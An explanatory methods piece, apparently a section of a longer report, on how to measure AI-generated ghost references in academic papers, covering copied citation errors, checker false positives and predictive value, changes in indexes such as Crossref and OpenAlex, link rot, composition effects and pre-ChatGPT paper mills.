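Sixteen papers from three AI conferences cite "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real paper, from 2020, is called "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, gives the wrong title, and they think the error may have spread this way.

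If so, the case shows how the misprint method can go wrong. An analyst using it would count one original error and 15 copies, and conclude that at least 15 of the 16 groups of authors had not consulted the paper. But all 16 may have read it and then taken the reference from its own web page.

In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents relied on Google Scholar's "cite" button when preparing references, and 41.5% admitted to pasting in references without checking them. The 2022 paper *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data* examined 281 references taken from Google Scholar, including some to non-academic documents, and found at least one error in 279 of them. A mistake in one Google Scholar record can therefore reach many papers even if no author copies from another.

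### What human error predicts

If people copy references from each other and from the same tools, the same errors should recur. A faulty reference should also tend to resemble a real work, because a person usually starts from one and gets some of its details wrong. The error rate should change slowly, since citing habits do. These are only tendencies, and several of the cases above are exceptions.

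Xu and colleagues do not list Heimdallr among their repeated errors, although a person probably made that error. Their ten most repeated invalid references account for only 48 of the 738 in their table, whereas 151 of the 196 misprints in the Kosterlitz–Thouless example were repeats. This difference does not mean that machines made the rest, because the two studies sampled citations differently. Simkin and Roychowdhury chose famous papers because thousands of citations to one work give an error many chances to repeat. Xu and colleagues looked at references to many works, most of which other papers in the sample would seldom cite. Repetition does not rule out AI either, because people can copy a reference that a model invented.

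A false reference's resemblance to a real work is weak evidence of human error. The van der Geer reference was not a garbled version of any real paper, and as far as anyone knows, neither was Heimdallr. Language models also garble real references, as when the science-fair officer's chatbot added false details to them. Finding the same wrong details in a paper from before ChatGPT, or in a record that authors could have copied, is stronger evidence of human error.

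There is some evidence of slow change. Dos Santos, Peroni and Mucheroni (2022), in *An analysis of citing and referencing habits across all scholarly disciplines*, examined 729 articles from 2019 and concluded that the causes of error Sweetland described in 1989 had persisted despite reference-management software. For example, about 55% of the journals gave authors unclear instructions. But they studied the causes of errors and did not repeat Sweetland's measurement, so the error rate may have changed.

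Error rates can also change quickly without AI. Genzinger and Wills report that the error rate in the *Canadian Journal of Anaesthesia* fell from 48% to 22% between 1990 and 1994, probably because the journal began to require a copy of the first page of every cited source. Citations of the van der Geer paper dropped from 74 in 2016 to 19 in the first ten months of 2017. Harzing thinks this was probably because Elsevier had stopped accepting new proposals for the two series that produced most of those citations. A new template or a faulty "cite" button could increase errors just as quickly.

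Auditors can look for copying or a shared tool by counting distinct errors as well as total errors, as Simkin and Roychowdhury did. In the distinct count, the AugMix title would count once instead of 16 times. If total errors per 1,000 references rise but distinct errors per 1,000 do not, the likely cause is copying or a shared tool. If distinct errors also become more common, language models are one possible source of the new mistakes.

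## False positives in tools that check references

Large audits start with software that flags suspect references, because nobody can look up millions by hand. Some of the flagged references are false positives, meaning sound references flagged by mistake. When Xu and colleagues ran their checker on 2.2 million references, it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking these up and found that 1,301 cited real papers and 490 cited websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. That left 739 invalid references, or 29% of those flagged. Counting every flagged reference as invalid would have overstated the number more than threefold.

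Several checkers also produce more false positives on references to recent papers, which can pass for a rise in errors.

### Where a checker goes wrong

The checker built by Xu and colleagues extracts the reference list from a paper's PDF and splits each reference into authors, title, venue and year. It then searches for the title in DBLP, an index of computing papers, then in Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. If all three searches fail, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the searches start over.

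Next, the checker scores how similar the title is to the closest one it found. The score uses Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one title into the other. A common version divides this number by the length of the longer title and subtracts the result from 1, so eight wrong characters in an 80-character title give a score of 0.9. Xu and colleagues set their threshold for flagging a reference at roughly this score.

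Tools that check references can wrongly flag sound ones at every step. In İlter's audit, text misread during PDF extraction produced most of the first published error rate. A search can also fail because the database does not contain the work or because the title has been translated. The programme chairs of ICLR (2026) reported that their checker had a "significant false positive rate" and flagged, for example, references in which authors had translated a non-English title into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references before the conference rejected any of them.

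Sometimes a search fails because the database doesn't respond. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for citation checkers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) corrected one tool's access keys and slowed its requests, and the share of references with at least one unfinished lookup fell from 53.7% to 10.0%. A checker that treats an unanswered request as a missing paper will flag more correct references when a database is overloaded.

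The rule for combining databases matters even more. Kim and colleagues looked up the same references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Flagging a reference if any one of the three lacked its title caught 83.5% of the bad references but also flagged 72.9% of the sound ones. Flagging it only if all three lacked the title cut false positives to 4.9% but caught 25.1% of the bad references. Many bad references escaped because they had a real title with false authors or a false venue.

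Even when a search finds the right work, the details in the record may not match the reference. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) point out in *CiteAnchor* that the preprint and published version of a paper can have different years and venues, and that database records are often incomplete. Their checker treats a missing detail differently from a contradictory one and has separate rules for papers, books and web pages. It wrongly flagged 54 of 2,889 sound references, while an older checker, CiteAudit, wrongly flagged 120 using the same language model.

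Whether a flag is a false positive can also depend on how the auditor defines an invalid reference. A 2021 paper cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. The authors and conference are right, but the real title is much longer and worded differently. Xu and colleagues count this reference as invalid, whereas an auditor looking only for nonexistent works would call the flag a false positive. Such cases are common. Of 423 references that a benchmark had labelled as fake, Tong and colleagues traced 252 to a real work. In 185 of those, only the listed authors were wrong.

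### How often checkers flag sound references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five openly available tools on 104 references they had verified by hand, of which 33 were problematic and 71 were sound.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
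| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

A tool's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty references it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound references it passes. HalRef flagged about three quarters of each group, so its flags did not help distinguish faulty references from sound ones in this test. This may be partly because HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one family of conferences.

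The test was small, and the 95% confidence interval for RefChecker's false-positive rate runs from about 39% to 62%. All the references came from three documents, with 65 from one document. Badalova and Mayr chose documents that contained hallucinated references.

RefChecker's developers got very different results. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used the tool to audit papers from four computing conferences and usually classified fewer than 1% of references as hallucinated, so the false-positive rate of their whole procedure must usually have been below about 1% too. They counted only nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists, ignored differences in year or venue, and ran a second web search on unresolved cases. Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong venues, faulty identifiers and outdated publication details as problems. A tool's false-positive rate therefore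 depends heavily on how people use it.

The false positive rate also depends on the references in the test. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes a laboratory test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 genuine references. In a second test, with references from actual papers, it wrongly flagged 1,380 of 2,889, or 48%. Tong and colleagues later gave the second test to GPT-5.6 Luna without letting it search. It wrongly flagged only 54 references but missed 347 of the 467 fakes.

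Some tests contain no valid references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of 100 known fakes from NeurIPS papers, but a tool that flagged every reference would have caught all 100. The paper states that its test cannot provide a false-positive rate.

The benchmark by Kim and colleagues includes sound references, but only those whose titles they found in at least two databases. This excludes the obscure reports and poorly indexed papers that checkers are most likely to flag wrongly. Tools that rely on databases will probably produce more false positives on real reference lists than on this benchmark.

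### What share of flags are right

The share of flagged references that are actually bad is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. It depends on the checker's sensitivity *s*, its false-positive rate *f* (which is 1 minus the specificity), and the share *p* of all references that are bad:

PPV = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Xu and colleagues provide numbers for an example. To test their threshold, they compared references to real papers with references that 13 language models had generated. The threshold flags 0.4% of the real references and 50.3% of the generated ones. If these figures are taken as *f* and *s*, and one reference in 1,000 is fabricated, then

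PPV = (0.503 × 0.001) / (0.503 × 0.001 + 0.004 × 0.999) ≈ 0.11

Out of 100,000 references, 100 would be fabricated. The checker would catch about 50 of them and also flag about 400 sound references, so only 11% of its flags would be right.

However, 50.3% underestimates the checker's sensitivity, because many of the references that the models generated were real and the checker was right to pass them. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the generated references it passed, and all were valid. The checker's sensitivity to invented titles is therefore probably close to 100%, which raises the PPV to about 20%. Even if it caught every fake, about four in five of its flags would be false, because sound references far outnumber fake ones.

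In the audit of published papers, 29% of flags were correct, although only about one reference in 3,000 was invalid. A false-positive rate of 0.4% would have produced about 8,800 false flags, but the research assistants found only 1,791. Xu and colleagues attribute most low similarity scores for real papers to noise such as misread characters, and they removed extraction errors before the hand check. This probably explains why the final false-positive rate was closer to 0.08%.

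The same checker did much better on references generated by language models, where 392 of a sample of 400 flagged references (98%) were invalid. About half of the generated references were fake, compared with 0.03% of the references in published papers. A benchmark with many fakes therefore makes a checker look more reliable than it will be in an audit. On the test Tong and colleagues used, 14% of the references were fake and 87.5% of CiteAnchor's flags were right. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, but only one fake per 1,000 references, about 4% of its flags would be right.

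Kim and colleagues make a similar calculation, assuming that 2% of references are hallucinated. At that rate, 16% of the flags from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4% of those from GPT-5.1 would be correct. They describe 2% as realistic for conferences but concede that the evidence for it is loose. That rate is far above the 0.03% that Xu and colleagues confirmed and the 0.14% in İlter's corrected count, so the share of correct flags may be even lower.

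False positives inflate counts of affected papers even more. Papers in the audit by Xu and colleagues had an average of 39 references. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false flag in a paper with 39 references is 1 − 0.996³⁹, or about 14%, but only 1.07% of the papers had a confirmed invalid reference.

### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows a checker's sensitivity and false-positive rate can estimate how many references are bad without looking up every flag. The share of references that the checker flags is *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

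*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

or, in terms of specificity,

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed the Rogan–Gladen correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction works well for common errors. Suppose software that detects misquotations has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and flags 25% of quotations. The corrected error rate is 18.8%. If the false-positive rate is really 11%, the corrected rate falls only to 17.7%.

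Subtracting a checker's false-positive rate works badly for rare errors such as ghost references. If a checker with perfect sensitivity flags 0.50% of references and its false-positive rate is 0.40%, the corrected rate is 0.10%. If the false-positive rate is really 0.45%, the corrected rate falls by half, and at 0.50% it falls to zero. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.40% to within 0.04 percentage points, an auditor would have to run the checker on about 96,000 references already known to be sound.

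Xu and colleagues looked up every flag, which avoids this problem but does not reveal the bad references that the checker missed. To look for those, they examined 400 references that it had passed and found no invalid ones. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.75%, or roughly 16,000 missed references in the whole audit, so their figure of 739 is best read as a minimum.

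### Hand-checking and the date of the paper

Denny and colleagues relied heavily on hand-checking when they audited 5,225 computing education papers published between 2021 and April 2026. They began with references that software had linked to a record in the ACM's database and found 1,278 whose authors did not match the record. In 450 of these, the software had linked the reference to the wrong work. Two people classified the other 828.

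The largest group, 229 references, came from faults in the ACM's database, which had altered references that were correct in print, for example by turning the name "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants, 150 cited committee reports and similar documents that people cite in many ways, and 36 had typos or unusual substitutes for "et al." The remaining 225 had errors in the author list.

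Denny and colleagues also searched Semantic Scholar for the references with no ACM record. Of those that appeared to cite a computing education venue, 239 had no match. Adding the 225 author errors gave 464 candidates. After repeated searches by hand, they classified only 30 (6%) as hallucinated. They found no such work for 13 of the 30, and the other 17 had a real title with at least some false authors.

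The 30 references appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026, and seven were in a single paper. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the only conference that could be compared across both years, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The same procedure found none in papers from 2021 to 2024. This is good evidence of a recent change, provided that the coders applied the same standard to old and new papers.

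The coders probably knew when each paper was published. They divided the 828 records evenly within each year and opened the original PDFs, and Denny and colleagues do not mention hiding the dates. Knowing the date could have affected their judgement, since three wrong authors may look like carelessness in a 2021 paper but a chatbot's work in a 2025 one. The 13 references without a matching work are less open to this bias than the 17 with real titles, because a search for a title gives the same result whatever the coder believes.

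Hiding the papers' dates would be difficult, because a reference to a 2024 article cannot come from a 2021 paper. An auditor could compare only references to works from before 2021, but would then miss many hallucinated references. When Xu and colleagues asked language models for references, 28% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025.

### Placebo periods

A *placebo period* is a period before AI use on which an auditor runs the same checker, so anything it flags must have another cause. For references, any period before ChatGPT's release can serve. Xu and colleagues found a confirmed invalid reference in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers in each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. Because the rate was already just under 1% before ChatGPT, AI could explain only the excess of about 0.7 percentage points.

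Subtracting the placebo rate also removes false positives if the checker produces them at a constant rate. The table shows two ways the checker's flags could rise from 430 to 500 per 100,000 references.

| Per 100,000 references | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| **More fabrication** | | |
| Fabricated references flagged | 30 | 100 |
| Sound references flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Total flags | 430 | 500 |
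| **More false positives** | | |
| Fabricated references flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Sound references flagged | 400 | 470 |
| Total flags | 430 | 500 |

In the first case, the false positives greatly inflate both totals but cancel when the auditor subtracts one from the other. More precisely, if *s* and *f* stay the same, then

*q*₂ − *q*₁ = (*s* − *f*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

where the subscripts stand for the two periods. For an accurate checker, *s* − *f* is close to 1, so the rise in flags is close to the true rise. But the ratio is misleading. Fabricated references more than tripled, while flags increased by only 16%.

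In the second case, the only change was that the checker became slightly worse at recognising sound references. The totals are the same as in the first case, so an auditor who sees only the totals cannot tell the two cases apart.

False positive rates can be much higher for recent papers. Kim and colleagues asked language models to judge references without searching, and compared results for sound references to papers from 2021–2023 and from 2024–2025. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the older group and 76% of the newer one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 10% to 60%. These models tend to flag papers too recent to be in their training data. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data was more recent, stayed at 7%, but even newer models may wrongly flag papers published after their own training.

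New papers cite recent work that may be missing from GPT-5.1's training data, so an audit that relied on the model's memory could find a steep rise in flagged references even if every reference were sound. A placebo period would not reveal the problem, because its papers cite works that the training data covers. Index drift can cause a similar problem for checkers that search databases.

A checker's error rate can also change while the references stay the same. Kim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 identical references and instructions in May and September 2026, and its false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. They attribute the difference to changes in the online service behind the model's name. An auditor who checked the old papers in May and the new ones in September could have mistaken this increase for a decline in the papers' accuracy. Checking both sets together, in random order,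 would prevent that mistake.

The false-positive rate also depends on which works are cited. Across 18 checkers, it averaged 44% for references to papers from the ICML conference and 9% for those from CVPR. Kim and colleagues link this difference to DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers. All the CVPR references had DOIs, and none of the ICML references did. If authors began to cite more ICML papers, the checkers would flag more references even if the authors made no new errors.

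An auditor needs to measure the false-positive rate separately in each period. For the recent period, the auditor can run the checker on new references that people have confirmed to be sound. This sample should include enough works without DOIs or database records to resemble a real reference list.

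## Changes in the indexes that records are checked against

The main scholarly indexes that auditors use to look up cited works have grown and changed their matching rules several times since 2020. These changes can create or hide a rise in unmatched references, depending on which index an auditor uses and when.

### What each index contains

Crossref is a membership organisation that registers DOIs, and its index contains what its members choose to register. It has more than 24,000 members and nearly 180 million records, according to Crossref's *Hit refresh* (2026). Publishers can also submit a paper's reference list, but Crossref acknowledges that close to half of the records have no references or have references with too little detail to link. If a publisher supplies the DOI of a cited work, Crossref assumes it is correct. Otherwise, its software searches for the most similar record and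 tries again later if it finds none. Crossref cannot match works without a DOI, or works whose DOI comes from another agency, such as DataCite.

OpenAlex is a free catalogue that grew out of Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft discontinued in 2021. It adds records from Crossref, PubMed, DataCite, university repositories and other sources. According to OpenAlex's *Works Overview*, a document that matches nothing in the catalogue becomes a new entry if it has an identifier or a usable title. To link references, OpenAlex looks for a DOI first and then compares other details. According to its *Citations*, it drops references to works it does not contain.

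Semantic Scholar combines data from more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers and its own web crawler. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how the platform's software extracts reference lists from PDFs and links each entry to a paper with a similar title and authors.

PubMed covers biomedical research. It lists papers from journals that the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) has selected, along with those in PubMed Central, the library's free full-text archive.

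Google Scholar collects scholarly documents from across the web. According to Tay, it also creates entries for some works that it has found only in reference lists, while OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to do so.

A missing link in one of these indexes is weak evidence that a work does not exist. In an older test of 2,000 references that publishers had supplied without a DOI, Crossref found that 806 (40%) had no matching record in its index. The matching method then in use missed 13% of the links it should have made, while a newer method missed 5%. At those rates, the old method would leave about 48% of the 2,000 references unlinked and the new one about 43%, so an auditor who relied on Crossref's links could see the unmatched rate fall by about five percentage points because of a software update. Crossref is now rebuilding its matching software and plans to include reference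 matching, so its links may change again.

### Changes since 2020

The table lists changes that could affect an audit. Its dates come mainly from announcements by the indexes' operators, including Crossref's *Amendments to membership terms to open reference distribution and include UK jurisdiction* (2022) and OpenAlex's *2024 in Review*.

| Date | Index | Change | Possible effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
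| 2019–2021 | Crossref | Added many missing links between older papers | Fewer unlinked references in old papers |
| June 2020 | PubMed Central | Began to include COVID-19 preprints | A different mix of papers |
| 2021 | Microsoft Academic Graph | Closed | Auditors who used it had to switch |
| June 2022 | Crossref | Made all deposited references public | More reference lists to check |
| January 2023 | PubMed Central | Began to include preprints on other subjects | A different mix of papers |
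| 2024 | OpenAlex | Began to match references without DOIs and to extract references from PDFs | Fewer unlinked references |
| November 2025 | OpenAlex | Rebuilt its system and added 190 million works | Fewer unmatched references |

The preprints in PubMed Central come from a pilot project of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The first phase added over 3,300 preprints about COVID-19, according to the Becker Medical Library. The second phase began on 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. According to the National Library of Medicine, it covers preprints on any subject if they have NIH support or an NIH-affiliated author and were posted to one of four servers in 2023 or later.

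An auditor who samples everything in PubMed Central will therefore pick up more unreviewed preprints from about the time chatbots became popular. If preprints have more unmatched references than journal articles, the average will rise even if neither group has changed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues left preprints out of their sample to avoid this (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). If an auditor uses PubMed to look up cited works, the new preprints will instead lower the average, because more references to preprints will match.

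OpenAlex's rebuild, called Walden, went live on 4 November 2025. Priem (2025), in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*, announced better reference parsing and 190 million new works from DataCite and institutional repositories. According to OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus*, searches leave out these new works unless the user asks for them, because many have little more than a title and an identifier. An auditor who includes them will find more real works, but an invented title will also be more likely to resemble a real one. The default catalogue has also grown, from about 278 million works, according to OpenAlex's earlier help page *xpac*, to more than 320 million now.

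Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the journal articles in OpenAlex before and after the rebuild, using copies of the database from September 2025 and February 2026. The number of articles published between 2018 and 2021 hardly changed, but the number from 2022 and 2023 rose by 1.7% and the number from 2024 by 3.2%. So in September 2025 the old database was probably still missing about 3% of the 2024 articles that the new one contains. An auditor who used only the old database would have failed to find recent articles more often than older ones, which could look like a rise in ghost references.

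Switching databases between periods can have the opposite effect and hide a real increase. Suppose an auditor checks early papers against an old index and later papers against a new one. Between the two periods, ghost references rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of all references, while references to real works missing from the index fall from 1.0% to 0.7%. The unmatched rate then falls from 1.1% to 1.0%, even though the share of ghost references has tripled.

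Haupka also found that OpenAlex now lists 8% more references for Elsevier's articles and 15% more for articles from IEEE, an engineering society, although it includes slightly fewer articles from both. An auditor who compared printed reference lists with OpenAlex's would find fewer gaps than before, whether or not authors had become more careful.

### Indexing lag

New works take time to reach an index. Crossref describes a case in which article A cites article B, but A's publisher registers a DOI before B's publisher does. Crossref cannot link the two until B has a record, so the reference stays unmatched until Crossref processes it again.

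This delay can raise the unmatched rate if authors start citing newer work. Suppose an auditor checks each year's papers soon after publication and fails to find 3% of cited works that are under six months old, but only 0.3% of older ones. If 5% of references are to new works, the unmatched rate is

0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 0.3% = 0.435%

If the share of new works rises to 8%, as it might in a field that has sped up, the rate becomes

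0.08 × 3% + 0.92 × 0.3% = 0.516%

The unmatched rate has risen by almost a fifth, although nobody has invented a reference and the index works as well as before.

The increase equals the difference between the two unmatched rates (2.7 percentage points) multiplied by the change in the share of new works. This gives a rough test of whether lag could explain a measured rise. By August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess of 0.21 percentage points in bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and 1.91 points in SSRN, which covers mainly social science. With the rates in this example, the share of new works would have to rise by about 8 percentage points to explain the bioRxiv excess and about 71 points to explain the SSRN excess. Lag could conceivably explain the excess in bioRxiv, but not the one in SSRN unless lag in SSRN's subjects is much worse than assumed here.

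If the auditor instead checks all years on the same day, the problem is concentrated in the latest papers. By January 2026, a work that was new when a 2021 paper cited it has had more than four years to enter the index, while one that was new when cited in December 2025 may have had only a few weeks. The unmatched rate will tend to rise in the last few months of the data, and this increase should shrink if the auditor repeats the check a year later. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and the data ran to August 2025, so works cited at the start of the rise had probably had at least a year to be indexed. Indexing lag might exaggerate the unmatched rate in the last few months, but it probably did not start the rise.

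### Entries without a document

Google Scholar puts the label "[CITATION]" on entries it has built from other papers' references. Many of these entries are for real works, such as books that exist only in print. Some are for Tay's blog posts, which scholarly papers have cited. But a ghost reference can get an entry in the same way. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates such an entry only after several papers have cited the same work.

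Auditors have to decide whether a citation-only entry proves that a work exists. Rejecting all such entries means counting some real but obscure works as ghosts, but accepting them all may let a ghost reference pass because Google Scholar has indexed the paper that contains it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a citation-only entry if it had at least three citations, and also accepted a work if its exact title appeared in at least three Google Scholar records.

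Under this rule, the ghost paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva and the van der Geer paper would both count as real, because each had far more than three citations. The rule therefore misses ghost papers invented by people as well as by machines. If it misses the same number per 1,000 references every year, the excess rate stays the same. But if authors increasingly copy ghost papers that language models invented, more of the recent ones will pass the three-citation test, and the audit will understate the rise.

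Zhao and colleagues found that citation-only entries have become more common. They counted references they could not trace to any document but whose titles appeared at least once in Google Scholar as a citation-only entry or in another paper. The share of these references rose steeply from 2024 in all four of their collections. Some of the increase could come from real works that Google Scholar had not yet indexed, so the increase does not measure how many ghosts the three-citation rule let through. They also tried a limit of two citations and still found a rise in unmatched references.

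Checkers that search the open web can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. Loose matching can hide ghost references even in an index without citation-only entries. In Crossref's test, 806 references had no matching record, and the newer method linked 15 of them to other works.

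### Dead links and invented addresses

Web pages can also disappear, which is called link rot. A dead link in a reference may therefore be the address of a page that has gone or an address that never existed.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, an April 2026 study, separates the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The study requested every address that ten AI tools had cited in answers to a set of research questions. It classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none. The table shows the results for five of the tools, all since replaced by newer models. The last column is a correction explained below.

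| Tool | Dead links | Stale | Classed as hallucinated | Hallucinated if the archive holds 80% of vanished pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

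OpenAI Deep Research had more dead links than GPT-4o, but fewer than half as many links that the study classed as hallucinated. An auditor who counted every dead link as hallucinated would have wrongly concluded that Deep Research hallucinated more links than GPT-4o.

The archive does not hold a copy of every page, so some of the links classed as hallucinated probably led to real pages. If *n* is the share of links that are dead, *s* the share with an archived copy, and *c* the share of vanished pages that the archive holds, then the share of invented addresses is

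*h* = *n* − *s*/*c*

The last column of the table uses an illustrative value of *c* = 0.8. If *c* were as low as 0.65, link rot could explain every dead link from OpenAI Deep Research. It could hardly explain those from GPT-4o, since none of that tool's roughly 34 dead links had an archived copy. The paper calls its hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, but gaps in the archive raise them.

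Some links look dead only because websites block automated requests. The researchers left out pages that refused access because 99.7% of them were live when checked with a real browser. In a separate set of answers from GPT-5.1, 18.2% of links went to Reddit, which restricts automated checks. Counting the Reddit links as dead would have raised the share of dead links from 8.5% to 26.7%.

Link rot tends to hide a rise in invented addresses, because links in older papers have had more time to go dead. If 2% of links go dead each year, about 11% of the links in a 2020 paper will be dead in 2026, compared with 2% in a 2025 paper. Even if another 5% of the addresses in the 2025 paper were invented, it would still have fewer dead links than the 2020 paper. Checking for archived copies corrects much of this bias, but creates a smaller one in the other direction if the archive has had less time to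 copy recent pages.

### Comparing old and new papers fairly

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by checking papers from every year against one frozen copy of an index. Zhao and colleagues did this in the first stage of their search, using a local database built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Meyer (2025) announced in *Walden snapshot available* that OpenAlex had kept its last pre-Walden copy available for download. Haupka advises researchers to report which copy they used. Auditors cannot freeze Google Scholar, but they can look up old and new papers there during the same few days.

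An auditor who wants to use a baseline from an earlier audit should recheck the old papers against the new index. In the example where ghost references tripled, 1.1% of the old papers' references were unmatched on the old index. On the new index, 0.8% would be unmatched (0.1% ghosts and 0.7% missing works). The new papers' rate of 1.0% is 0.2 percentage points above that baseline, which is the true increase in ghost references.

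A frozen index will still cover older works better than new ones, so the auditor should also compare cited works of equal age. They could, for example, count only references to works that were at least a year old when the index was frozen. However, Xu and colleagues found that models invent recent works more often than old ones, so this restriction leaves out many hallucinated references.

An auditor can also deal with lag by waiting and searching again. In the lag example, a sample of 100,000 references from each period would include 435 unmatched references in the earlier period and 516 in the later one. If the index eventually covers the new works as well as the old ones, a second search a year after each first search would leave 300 unmatched in each period, and the apparent rise would disappear. The auditor has to repeat the search for both periods and should accept only records that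 lead to the work itself, because a ghost may have gained a Google Scholar entry in the meantime.

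## Changes in who publishes and how much

An auditor with a perfect checker and a frozen index could find a rising error rate even if no author had become less careful. In an invented example, careful authors get 0.1% of their references wrong and careless authors get 1% wrong. If all reference lists are equally long and the careless authors triple their output while the careful authors' output stays the same, the overall error rate rises.

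| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by careful authors | 900 | 900 |
| Papers by careless authors | 100 | 300 |
| Careless authors' share of papers | 10% | 25% |
| Average error rate | 0.19% | 0.325% |

The average rises by 71% because more of the papers come from careless authors. This is a *composition effect*, a change in an average caused by a shift in the mix of groups rather than by changes within them. The average would still rise, to 0.285%, if both groups improved and their error rates fell to 0.08% and 0.9% in the later year.

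If neither group's error rate changes, the average error rate rises by the increase in the careless share times the gap between the two rates, here 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 percentage points. Composition could add at most 0.9 points in this example, if careless authors went from writing none of the papers to writing all of them. Composition could explain the 1.91-point excess that Zhao and colleagues estimated in SSRN only if some SSRN authors had far higher error rates before AI than the careless authors in this example.

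### Longer reference lists

Papers with more references have more chances to contain an error. If 3 in 10,000 references are wrong and errors occur independently, the share of papers with at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of references per paper. This gives 0.9% for 30 references and 1.5% for 50. Real errors cluster in certain papers, which lowers both figures, but the share still grows with the length of the list.

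Reference lists have been getting longer for decades. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that lists grew in all five disciplines they studied. This growth has recently levelled off in computer science and physics but sped up in the health and life sciences.

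Some of the measured growth in references per paper comes from better records. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that the share of papers with no recorded references fell from 86.7% for 1945 to 31.4% for 2022. An auditor who counts a missing reference list as zero references will see the average rise as databases fill these gaps.

The mix of article types matters too, since reviews usually cite more works than other papers. Between 2000 and 2024, the number of regular papers grew 2.6-fold, narrative reviews 4.4-fold and systematic reviews 40-fold, according to *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025).

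Longer reference lists probably explain little of the recent rise in ghost references. Xu and colleagues found that the share of computing papers with ghost references rose from just under 1% to 1.61% in 2025. Lists would have had to grow by about 65% that year for length alone to explain the increase. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average reference section in computer science took ten years to grow by 85%, from 682 to 1,261 words.

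### Paper mills before ChatGPT

Paper mills could shift the mix of papers towards careless work, but they are older than ChatGPT. Researchers have written about them since 2013, according to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* (Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues, 2024), which cites an estimate that paper mills produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021.

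Some early evidence comes from odd wording. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, found papers that called artificial intelligence "counterfeit consciousness" and a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, "irregular timberland". They suspected that authors had used translation, rewriting or text-generating software. Many of these papers appeared in one Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Four of its volumes from early 2020 contained 174 articles, and four from early 2021 contained 499. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 108 days to 25. An audit covering this journal would have included almost three times as many of its papers a year later.

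One of these papers, online since November 2020, cites works that Cabanac and colleagues could not find. One reference describes a study that "utilizes a counterfeit neural organization with various information sources and yields". This looks like a real title about an artificial neural network with multiple inputs and outputs, garbled by rewriting software. If so, software was creating ghost references two years before ChatGPT, and the baseline rate includes machine-made errors as well as human ones. Subtracting the baseline removes both.

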